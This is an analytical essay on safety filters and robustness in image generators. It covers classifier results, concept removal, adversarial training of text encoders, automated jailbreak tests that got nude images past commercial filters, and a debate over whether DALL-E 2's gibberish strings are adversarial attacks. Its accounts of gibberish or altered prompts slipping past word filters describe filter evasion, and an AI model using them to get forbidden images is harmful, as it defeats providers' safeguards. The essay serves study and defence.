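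Some pictures had only a small forbidden area. To train the classifier to detect these, OpenAI took harmless pictures and covered a fifth of each with a forbidden one. It also pasted harmless pictures into other harmless ones, because the classifier might otherwise have learned to detect pasting instead of forbidden content. It then ran the classifier on three overlapping parts of each picture instead of only the centre.

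| Version of the classifier | Harmless pictures wrongly flagged | Forbidden pictures found, early users' images | Forbidden pictures found, 64 hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.3% | 73.5% | 1.6% |
| Better settings and relabelled data | 9.6% | 89.8% | 37.5% |
| More relabelled data and pasted pictures | 10.4% | 92.5% | 64.1% |
| Three parts of each picture | 10.4% | 93.9% | 78.1% |

The baseline found one of the 64 hard cases and the final version found 50, but the final version still flagged about one in ten of the harmless pictures in that test (first column of figures). Another drawback of an image check is that it runs only after the provider has paid to generate the image.

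When the classifier flagged a picture, DALL-E 3 could resubmit the prompt and use the classifier to steer the denoising away from suggestive content, which is the older classifier guidance method in reverse. On a set of innocent prompts that risked producing suggestive pictures, the share that did so fell to 0.7%.

These checks do not protect a model that people run without them. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* reports that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested the nine most popular image-editing models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Seven produced a sexualised picture when asked for one directly.

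### How much the layers add to each other

ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April 2026, checks the request before it reaches the image model, then all text and pictures that go into the model, and finally the result. OpenAI tested it on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to determine whether the picture broke the rules. OpenAI then measured how many of the offending pictures each check would have caught.

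| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

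The image check was stronger than the prompt check. In standard mode, it caught 129 pictures that the prompt check missed, while the prompt check caught 60 that the image check missed.

Layers of defence help most when they fail on different pictures. In standard mode, if the two checks had failed independently, both would have missed about 20 of the 685 pictures (12.7% of 22.8%). They both missed 27, only a few more. In thinking mode, independent failures would have let about 56 pictures past both checks, and 58 got through. A prompt that gets past the text check therefore seems only slightly more likely than usual to get past the image check.

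Thinking mode looks worse in the middle of the table and slightly better at the bottom. OpenAI trained it to turn a forbidden request into a safe one, so it drew far fewer offending pictures. The remaining ones were probably harder to detect.

OpenAI warns that these rates don't describe ordinary use, because the prompts were deliberately adversarial. The results also exclude false alarms. A system that blocked every picture would have scored 100%, so the rates don't measure how much harmless work the checks prevent.

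OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports the same test for two newer models, Sunburst and Flare. Forbidden pictures got through for 1.09% of the test prompts with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences is statistically significant. In the sexual category, Sunburst produced harmless pictures for only 10.4% of the prompts and the safeguards blocked another 89.1%, so the protection there comes almost entirely from the filters.

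### Removing concepts from the model

One defence is to leave forbidden pictures out of the training data, because no prompt should be able to produce something the model can't draw. OpenAI did this with the most explicit pictures for DALL-E 3. Strict filters have side effects, however. Women were overrepresented in the sexual pictures that OpenAI's broad filters removed, so the model became less likely to draw women. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI relaxed the broad filters and added narrower ones.

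Concept removal instead changes a model after training. In a common version, the developer adjusts the network so that its noise prediction for a forbidden concept c matches a harmless target:

minimise ‖ε_new(xₜ | c) − ε_target‖²

Here xₜ is the unfinished picture and ε_new is the prediction of the network being adjusted. The target can be the old network's prediction for some harmless replacement concept. Another option is to reverse classifier-free guidance:

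ε_target = ε_old(xₜ | ∅) − η · (ε_old(xₜ | c) − ε_old(xₜ | ∅))

If the old network predicts 0.2 for a pixel without a caption and 0.3 with the forbidden caption, and η is 1, the target is 0.1. The new network learns to move away from the concept whenever a prompt names it. Many methods also require predictions for other concepts to stay roughly the same, because the change would otherwise damage harmless pictures.

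This training teaches the network a new response only to the words that name a concept, so a different string may still produce the old pictures. Of the 17 editing methods that the 2024 survey compares, only three were designed to withstand adversarial prompts as well as open requests. According to *DiSCO*, later attacks have recovered concepts from models that were supposed to have lost them.

*TEA* (2026) retrains only the text encoders, so the same encoders can work in several generators. It tested encoders retrained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 in FLUX.1-dev, without further training. The protection was much weaker there than in Stable Diffusion, and one attack succeeded 48.1% of the time. This might be because FLUX's image model can still draw the blocked concept and does much of the work of interpreting the prompt, or simply because nobody had adjusted the encoders for FLUX.

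### Text encoders trained on altered text

The defences so far are mostly about safety. For robustness, the most direct approach is to train the text encoder on damaged prompts. *Robustness in Both Domains* does this with a method called LEAF, which adapts the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues to text:

min over θ of the average of [ max over S′ of ‖f(S) − f_θ(S′)‖² ]

S is a caption, S′ is the same caption with up to k characters changed, f is the original encoder, and f_θ is the copy in training. The worst change is now the edit that moves the embedding furthest, and the copy learns to give the edited caption the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. If the original encoder puts "a red bus" at (1, 0) and the copy puts "a red bks" at (0.6, 0.8), the squared distance is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8, and training reduces it. Because the target is the original embedding, the new encoder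 can be used in an existing generator without retraining the image model.

A thorough search for the most harmful edit would take too long for every caption. LEAF tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the most harmful position, and then tries 50 random characters there. This took 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 captions, while two versions of an earlier method took 15 and 118 seconds and produced encoders hardly more robust than LEAF's. The final training used 80,000 captions and one-character edits.

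Because changing a single character can turn "bear" into "beer", the developers excluded edits that create a new English word. This rule also helped preserve CLIP's accuracy at labelling photographs, which fell from 74.7% to 72.6% after training with the rule and to 65.5% without it.

For each encoder, they then searched for the most harmful edits to ordinary captions and measured how well the resulting pictures matched the original captions. The scores are CLIP similarities multiplied by 100.

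| Characters changed | Stable Diffusion 1.5, usual encoder | Stable Diffusion 1.5, LEAF | SDXL, usual encoders | SDXL, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

LEAF does little harm on clean prompts, but it also helps little when only one character is changed in a prompt for Stable Diffusion 1.5. With two changed characters in SDXL, it recovers about a third of the image quality lost to the attack. It restores the embeddings better, raising the average similarity between clean and damaged captions from 0.48 to 0.76, more than halfway back to normal. The smaller recovery in the images fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the encoder isn't the only weak part.

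One result links robustness to safety. When four characters were changed in ordinary captions, the share of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images that triggered its filter for sexual content rose from 0.64% to 2.70%. With LEAF, it rose from 0.46% to 1.44%. Some of these may be false alarms, but a prompt that loses its meaning can evidently produce images the user never intended.

LEAF is less useful against gibberish prompts, because its training needs a clean caption to supply the correct embedding, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" isn't an altered version of any clean caption. The method also doesn't cover attacks that replace whole words, because these often change the prompt's meaning.

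### Robustness still gets less attention

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which covers work up to June 2024, found no defence against ungrammatical prompts with a few stray characters or typos. It found many attempts to help generators handle complicated but well-formed prompts, and many more defences for safety.

Other work besides LEAF now addresses that gap. *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding Level Augmentation* (2025) compares three versions of a model on many misspellings of a request for a photo of a clock, but none is consistently best. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* reports that some newer training methods make the encoders considerably more stable but don't solve the problem.

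Most work still seems to be on safety, so the imbalance that the survey described probably remains, although this is based on a few publications rather than a count of the field. *TEA*, *DiSCO* and *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, all published between August and October 2026, present defences against forbidden pictures. OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 report how often forbidden pictures get through, but not how often a misspelt prompt gives the right picture.

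One reason may be that the goal is harder to define. A model should ignore the typo when a user mistypes "shop", but preserve a spelling mistake that the user wants on a shop sign. *Imag-Eval* (2026) tested generators on prompts that ask for text containing deliberate typos. Current models made substantially larger errors on these prompts, and in 30% of the failures they produced different misspellings from the ones requested.

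### The White Circle tests of October 2026

White Circle, an AI security company, ran an automated search for prompts that get nude pictures past the safeguards of commercial generators. It published its main results in September 2026 and then tested newer models from OpenAI and Google. EURweb gives these success rates:

| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Google, Nano Banana 2 | 9.5% |
| Google, Nano Banana 2.1 | 20.7% |
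| OpenAI, DALL-E 3 | 13.3% |
| OpenAI, GPT-Image-2 | 3.3% |
| OpenAI, GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 7.8% |

Both of the newest models did more than twice as badly as their immediate predecessors. GPT-Image-2.5-Flare still did better than DALL-E 3, so results haven't steadily worsened over the three years.

White Circle hasn't established the cause. According to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, the company guesses that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that developers may have put more effort into new abilities than into safeguards. Changes to the filters could also be responsible.

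OpenAI's own test had the opposite result. In the sexual category, forbidden pictures got through for 1.04% of prompts with Flare and 2.07% with Images 2.0, which would fit two and four prompts out of 193. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also used a fixed set of prompts, whereas White Circle's program kept looking for new ones that worked. A model can improve against known attacks and still become more vulnerable to new ones. According to Infobae, White Circle sent its requests through a public programming interface, which may not have the same safeguards as ChatGPT.

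An attempt counted as successful if at least one of three pictures broke the nudity rules. For Nano Banana 2.1, the share of individual pictures that broke them could be anywhere from about 7%, if each successful attempt gave one such picture, to 20.7%, if all three did. The tests cover only nudity, and they don't measure false alarms or whether altered prompts give the right picture. Dmitrii Kharlapenko, a research engineer at White Circle, told reporters that the field has no agreed minimum standard for measuring such weaknesses, which makes it hard to compare these rates with anyone else's.

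The rates also don't measure how often ordinary users receive forbidden pictures, which depends on what people ask for and how much they generate. CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026) says OpenAI's image tools produce about 4 billion pictures a week. If one in a million were forbidden, that would be 4,000 a week. The article also reports that OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November. White Circle ran its tests before then, so the rates above don't apply to OpenAI's current version.

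Measuring ordinary use requires a sample of what a system produces. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) sampled 20,000 pictures made by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, in the last week of 2025. About half showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January 2026, the share had fallen below 10%, which suggests that X had added safeguards. Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures.

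## Whether the gibberish prompts were an attack on intended behaviour

In a June 2022 article for The Conversation, Aaron Snoswell, a research fellow in computational law and AI accountability at Queensland University of Technology, called DALL-E 2's "secret language" an example of an adversarial attack. He described such an attack as a way to "break the intended behaviour of the system" by deliberately choosing inputs that the AI handles badly.

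The gibberish prompts were an attack in this sense only if someone chose them on purpose, DALL-E 2 had an intended behaviour for them, and the results departed from that behaviour. Intended behaviour here means what the developers, or users relying on the system, want it to do with a given input. Gilmer and colleagues would also require the failure to serve somebody's goal, because they wrote that the phrase "adversarial example" requires a clear concept of an adversary.

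### Choosing the string on purpose

Daras and Dimakis typed "Apoploe vesrreaitais" on purpose, but they didn't yet know that DALL-E 2 would draw birds. If an attack means choosing an input because the AI handles it badly, their first try wasn't an attack, but later tries were, including any by people who had read about the string on Twitter.

Daras and Dimakis found the string by trying many and keeping the consistent ones, which also resembles an attacker's search. Unlike Maus and colleagues, whose program had a fixed target, they accepted whatever subject turned up.

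Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, use a stricter definition, under which an input is adversarial only if someone crafted it specifically to make a model answer incorrectly. Daras and Dimakis copied the bird string from letters DALL-E 2 had drawn, so on a literal reading they crafted nothing. Millière's made-up words, such as "uccoisegeljaros", fit the crafting requirement better, since he describes them as "adversarially designed" to evoke particular concepts.

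It would be odd to exclude found strings altogether, because a string that an attacker finds can work as well as one the attacker constructs. Gilmer and colleagues' definition covers both, since it requires only that an adversary supplied the input.

### What DALL-E 2 should have done with nonsense

A nonsense word has no correct picture, so it is hard to say what DALL-E 2 got wrong. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's definitions make the difficulty easy to locate. They assume that every input i has a true label, gt(i), and a model M makes an error when

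M(i) ≠ gt(i)

The comparison between actual and intended output comes from work on image classifiers, but it also applies to prompts. The intended output for "a red bus" is any picture that shows a red bus. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" has no intended output, so nobody can make the comparison.

One reply is that the correct output for a nonsense word is no picture. Fenaux and Kerschbaum allow the set of labels to include ⊥, a symbol that computer scientists commonly use for "no answer". If ⊥ is the true label of a nonsense word, then any picture, including one of a bird, is an error.

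But DALL-E 2 always drew something when a prompt was meaningless, so under this standard every nonsense string would count as a successful attack. "Qwxzv" would work as well as the bird string, and Daras and Dimakis would not have needed experiments to find one. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to avoid threat models in which a practical attack always succeeds, because there is little to learn from them.

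Users also probably wouldn't want a generator to refuse unknown words. The comedian Guy Kelly typed "crungus" to see what a generator would produce. Millière considered blocking unknown words as a defence and noted that it would have a drawback. Such a rule would presumably block unusual surnames, foreign words, typing mistakes and names that novelists invent.

A milder standard would let the model produce a picture but require it to be no more specific than the prompt. If 3% of the pictures from an empty prompt showed birds, about 3% of the pictures from a nonsense prompt should too. A string that produced birds 90% of the time would clearly fail, and researchers could measure by how much.

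However, nearly all nonsense might fail this standard to some degree, since even Fraser's strings of random consonants somewhat influenced Stable Diffusion's pictures. Nothing in DALL-E 2's training pushed it to choose subjects at random for meaningless words. The standard is a sensible proposal for what a generator should do, but it isn't evidence of what OpenAI intended in 2022.

Brown and colleagues proposed a bird-or-bicycle contest that penalised classifiers only for mistakes on clear pictures, so a classifier would not be penalised for answering "bird" to an ambiguous one. If the same rule applied to prompts, the birds DALL-E 2 drew in response to gibberish would be neither right nor wrong, because the prompts had no clear meaning.

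### A bird as a reasonable guess

OpenAI may have wanted DALL-E 2 to produce the best image it could for every prompt, however odd. In that case, generating birds from a gibberish prompt could count as a success.

People also attach meanings to nonsense words, such as "kiki" and "bouba", and the bird string looks rather like the Latin name of a species. An illustrator given it without explanation might well draw an animal, or perhaps a swift if they knew that swifts belong to the family Apodidae.

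Snoswell thought the string's resemblance to "Apodidae", the Latin name of a bird family, was a plausible explanation for the images of birds. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the string broke the system's intended behaviour. If DALL-E 2 drew birds because it had learned that name, it was using its training normally.

This defence is weaker for "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which does not suggest bugs to most readers. An illustrator would also know that the bird was a guess. If asked for ten sketches, most illustrators would probably also try a beetle or a fern, or ask the client what the word meant. DALL-E 2 kept returning birds and other flying things and gave no sign that the prompt was unclear.

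A survey could measure how reasonable the guess was. Suppose 100 people see the string and pick its most likely subject from a list of 20. If they choose at random, about five will pick birds, and the chance that ten or more will is under 3%. If 30 people picked birds, DALL-E 2's response would look like ordinary interpretation. If only five did, the model would be associating the string with birds when people don't.

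### Unpredictability as a security problem

Daras and Dimakis were concerned that a system may behave in "wildly unpredictable ways". They considered this a significant problem, "especially for some applications", even if it happens rarely and only with gibberish. They called for models that behave "as humans would expect", but didn't argue that some other picture would have been correct.

The bird string's output is "unpredictable" only to someone who hasn't tried it. Someone who has can predict birds quite well. An attacker needs this consistency, because a string that gives something different every time is of little use. The string for bugs is less predictable, which makes it a worse tool. Daras and Dimakis seem to have recognised this, since they wrote that prompts which "consistently generate images" challenge confidence in the models.

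How much the unpredictability matters depends on what the pictures are for. Someone playing with DALL-E 2 loses nothing when a nonsense word produces a bird. But a shop might automatically generate a picture for each of its product descriptions, and a corrupted product name could then put a bird in an advertisement for a drill. The shop relies on the picture matching the product, so there is an intended behaviour, even if OpenAI never decided what should happen with nonsense. Daras and Dimakis's argument is convincing for uses like this one, but it makes the strings a reliability problem, which can occur without an attacker.

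Snoswell added that if the AI interprets gibberish in unintended ways, it might do the same with meaningful words. That doesn't follow from the DALL-E 2 strings. Ordinary words appear in many captions and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" presumably appeared in none, so a model could misinterpret the gibberish and still be reliable on ordinary words. His conclusion did turn out to be correct for later generators. Liu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion left the cat out of "a cat chasing a dog", but they found this by searching through ordinary sentences, and the gibberish didn't indicate which ones would fail.

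### Millière's broader sense of "attack"

Millière's position falls between Snoswell's and the objections to it. He held that made-up words are adversarial attacks in a broad sense but not in the traditional one, which requires a small change to an input that the model otherwise handles correctly. Fenaux and Kerschbaum make a similar distinction. They call an adversarial example "grounded" if it was built from a harmless input, but their general definition doesn't require this.

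Made-up words also reverse the traditional case. When an attacker makes invisible changes to a photograph of a bus, people still see a bus, but the classifier's answer changes. Millière combined "uccelli" and three other words for birds into "uccoisegeljaros", a word most people could not understand, and DALL-E 2 still drew birds.

If "uccoisegeljaros" is an altered version of "uccelli", then DALL-E 2 was right to draw a bird. A developer could even count this as robustness, since it identified the subject from a badly misspelled word.

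A gibberish word causes trouble only when a person or program has to recognise the subject by reading the prompt. The obvious example is a safety filter, which Snoswell mentioned, as did Daras and Dimakis. Snoswell also compared the DALL-E 2 strings with the trigger phrases that can make some language models produce racist text. Such a phrase can be as meaningless as the bird string, but racist text is still the wrong response, because the developers don't want it for any input. The objection that nonsense has no correct output therefore fails when a provider has forbidden certain outputs altogether.

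### Curious users and attackers

*Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a set of slides from 2018, recommends defining an attack as a formal game, stating what the attacker can submit and what each side has to lose. The two sides' interests don't have to be exact opposites, because a defender may lose something with every mistake while the attacker gains only from particular ones. For example, an intruder at a secure building needs the face-recognition system to mistake him for someone with access, and gains nothing if it mistakes him for someone else without access.

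A person who types the bird string out of curiosity seems to gain nothing from the system's mistake. One test is whether the person would have been just as satisfied if the system had worked properly. A curious user would probably be happy with a message saying that the word was unknown, while someone who wanted a forbidden picture would not.

However, if an attack requires a hostile person, researchers hardly ever carry one out. Szegedy and colleagues gained only a discovery from making a classifier label a bus as an ostrich, and their pictures are the original adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "intended to cause harm", which taken literally would exclude those pictures.

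It is sensible to count a string as a tool for attacks if someone with a real goal could use it, whatever the person who found it had in mind. Lock-picking is likewise a way to break into houses, even when a hobbyist practises it on her own front door.

This helps Snoswell only a little, because few people have a reason to disguise a request for pictures of birds. The security argument depends on strings that produce forbidden subjects, and Daras and Dimakis showed none. But Snoswell's definition doesn't mention a goal, so under it a curious user who deliberately breaks the intended behaviour is carrying out an attack, even if nobody gains from it.

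### Attacks and ordinary bugs

Leaving out the goal makes the definition very broad. Someone who notices that a generator forgets the cat in "a cat chasing a dog", and types the sentence again to show a friend, has deliberately chosen an input that the AI handles badly. So has anyone who reproduces a fault for a bug report. If these are attacks, the word covers every bug that a person triggers twice. (The NIST taxonomy avoids this by excluding failures that need no adversary.)

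Gilmer and colleagues similarly found it unclear why image classifiers' errors on slightly altered pictures should be a different kind of security problem from other errors. A fallen stop sign, for example, is just as dangerous whether a vandal or the wind knocked it over.

Distinguishing attacks from bugs is still useful in practice, because an attacker can make a failure far more frequent. Suppose one prompt in a million triggers a fault, and a service receives ten million prompts a day. The service will have about ten failures a day. If someone who benefits from the fault learns of it and submits a triggering prompt 10,000 times in one day, the service will have about 10,010. A developer who knows only the accidental rate will badly underestimate how often the fault occurs.

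The bird string has 19 letters, and there are roughly 8 × 10²⁶ possible strings of that length, so practically nobody will ever type it by accident. If it were the only string of its kind, it would matter only to people who used it deliberately. Daras and Dimakis's worry about rare, unpredictable behaviour makes more sense for odd strings as a group, because prompts often contain mistyped words and unfamiliar names.

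### The request to restore a missing photograph

A case from 2026 raises the same issue more clearly, though it involves no gibberish. In May, Kris Kashtanova, a self-described expert in creative AI, shared a prompt on X for use with ChatGPT. The user asks the chatbot to restore an attached photograph but attaches none. The user also apologises for how strange the photograph is and tells the chatbot to generate an image without asking questions or giving explanations. The prompt spread widely in June.

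Phonandroid's *Essayez cette invite dans ChatGTP et Gemini, le résultat est étonnant* describes trying the prompt out of curiosity. ChatGPT invented a scene in a park with a pig pulling a cart and an elderly man. Other users got a cat riding a turtle and a dinosaur on a scooter. The wording may explain some of this, since the user tells the chatbot that the photograph is extremely strange. Google's Gemini replied that there was no photograph and asked for one. When the site added a request for something family-friendly that broke no rules, Gemini instead produced a French family portrait dated 1908.

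Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* reported almost the reverse. ChatGPT kept replying that nothing was attached, and invented a scene only when the reporter uploaded a blank white image. Gemini returned the blank image unchanged but made up pictures when there was no attachment. Neither chatbot seems to have had a reliable way to handle the request.

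The Indian Express reports that the security company Mindgard used altered versions of the prompt to get sexual and violent pictures from ChatGPT, and that OpenAI then added safeguards. OpenAI also said it was working on having ChatGPT ask for the missing image instead of generating one.

OpenAI stated the intended behaviour for the missing-photo request, which nobody had done for the bird string. The example also weakens the argument that DALL-E 2 can't have failed because nonsense has no correct picture. The missing-photo request has no correct picture either, since nobody can restore a photograph they don't have, but a model can still respond correctly by asking for it. DALL-E 2 couldn't ask questions, so the argument is stronger for it than for a chatbot that can.

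The comparison is limited because OpenAI was talking about missing files, not unknown words. If a user mentions an attached photograph that isn't there, something has gone wrong with the message, but a message containing a made-up name may be complete, and asking about the name could annoy the user.

OpenAI also announced the intended behaviour only after the failures had become public, so one could suspect it of making up the rule afterwards. The tests suggest otherwise, since both chatbots had already pointed out the missing file on some attempts. (ChatGPT also told Android Authority's reporter that it should have said there was nothing to restore. That is weaker evidence, because chatbots tend to agree with criticism.)

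The user had also forbidden questions, which makes the problem harder. Android Authority suspected that this instruction, combined with the one to create an image, caused what it called a glitch. Someone who typed the prompt for fun wanted an invented picture and got one, so nothing failed from that user's point of view. But someone who had really forgotten to attach a damaged family photograph would want to know, even after writing "no questions", and the chatbot receives the same text from both. Asking is the better response because it only briefly interrupts the first user's fun and saves the second from receiving a picture of strangers.

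### Five cases compared

The table applies the conditions to this request and four other inputs. Someone chose all five on purpose, so they differ in the intended response and the goal. In the hypothetical fourth case, a provider doesn't want its generator to draw birds, so it rejects any prompt containing the word "bird".

| Input | Intended response | An attack if it must be a small change to a correctly handled input? | An attack by Snoswell's definition? | An attack if the failure must also serve a goal? |
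|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a bus with invisible changes, labelled "ostrich" | "Bus" | Yes | Yes | Only if someone benefits from the wrong label |
| Static labelled as a digit | Unclear, if digits are the only labels | No | Only if any digit is a mistake | Only if a digit is a mistake and someone benefits |
| Bird string, typed from curiosity | Unclear | No | Only if DALL-E 2 should have done something else | No |
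| Bird string, typed to get a bird where "bird" is blocked | No picture of a bird | No | Yes | Yes |
| Request to restore a missing photograph, typed from curiosity | A request for the photograph | No | Yes | No |

Under Snoswell's definition, whether the static and the bird string typed from curiosity count as attacks depends on what the system should do with a meaningless input. A clear rule about outputs would settle this, but learning more about the user wouldn't. For example, if a phone should open only for its owner's face, unlocking for static is an error regardless of what the static "really" shows.

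The altered photograph produces a clear error whoever made it. The user's purpose matters only if the definition of an attack requires a goal, in which case a criminal who submits the picture is making an attack and a researcher who submits it is running an experiment. The missing-photo request also produces a failure by OpenAI's own standard, but a person who types it to see a pig pulling a cart is attacking ChatGPT only in Snoswell's broad sense. A person who alters the request to get pictures that OpenAI forbids is attacking it in the narrower sense too.

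Typing "Apoploe vesrreaitais" to get images of birds is an attack in the narrower sense only if the provider forbids such images and the user is trying to get around that rule. If birds are allowed, a user who wants them can type the string, but "bird" would work just as well. If birds are blocked and a user gets one by typing the string out of curiosity, the provider's rule has failed, but the user wasn't trying to break it.

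In that situation, the image model may have done nothing unusual. It drew a bird from a string that it associates with birds, and the failure was in the filter, which lacked that association. Fenaux and Kerschbaum represent any form of detection in a system by a function D, which ideally gives 1 for an adversarial input and 0 for a harmless one. A list of forbidden words gives 0 for the bird string. A human moderator would probably find the string suspicious, even without knowing what it would produce.

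Gilmer and colleagues similarly argued that a burst of unintelligible noise played to a voice assistant can be more or less suspicious than a slightly altered recording, depending on where the device is and who is listening. Gibberish prompts are a good disguise only when no person reads them, which is probably the norm for a service that produces millions of pictures.
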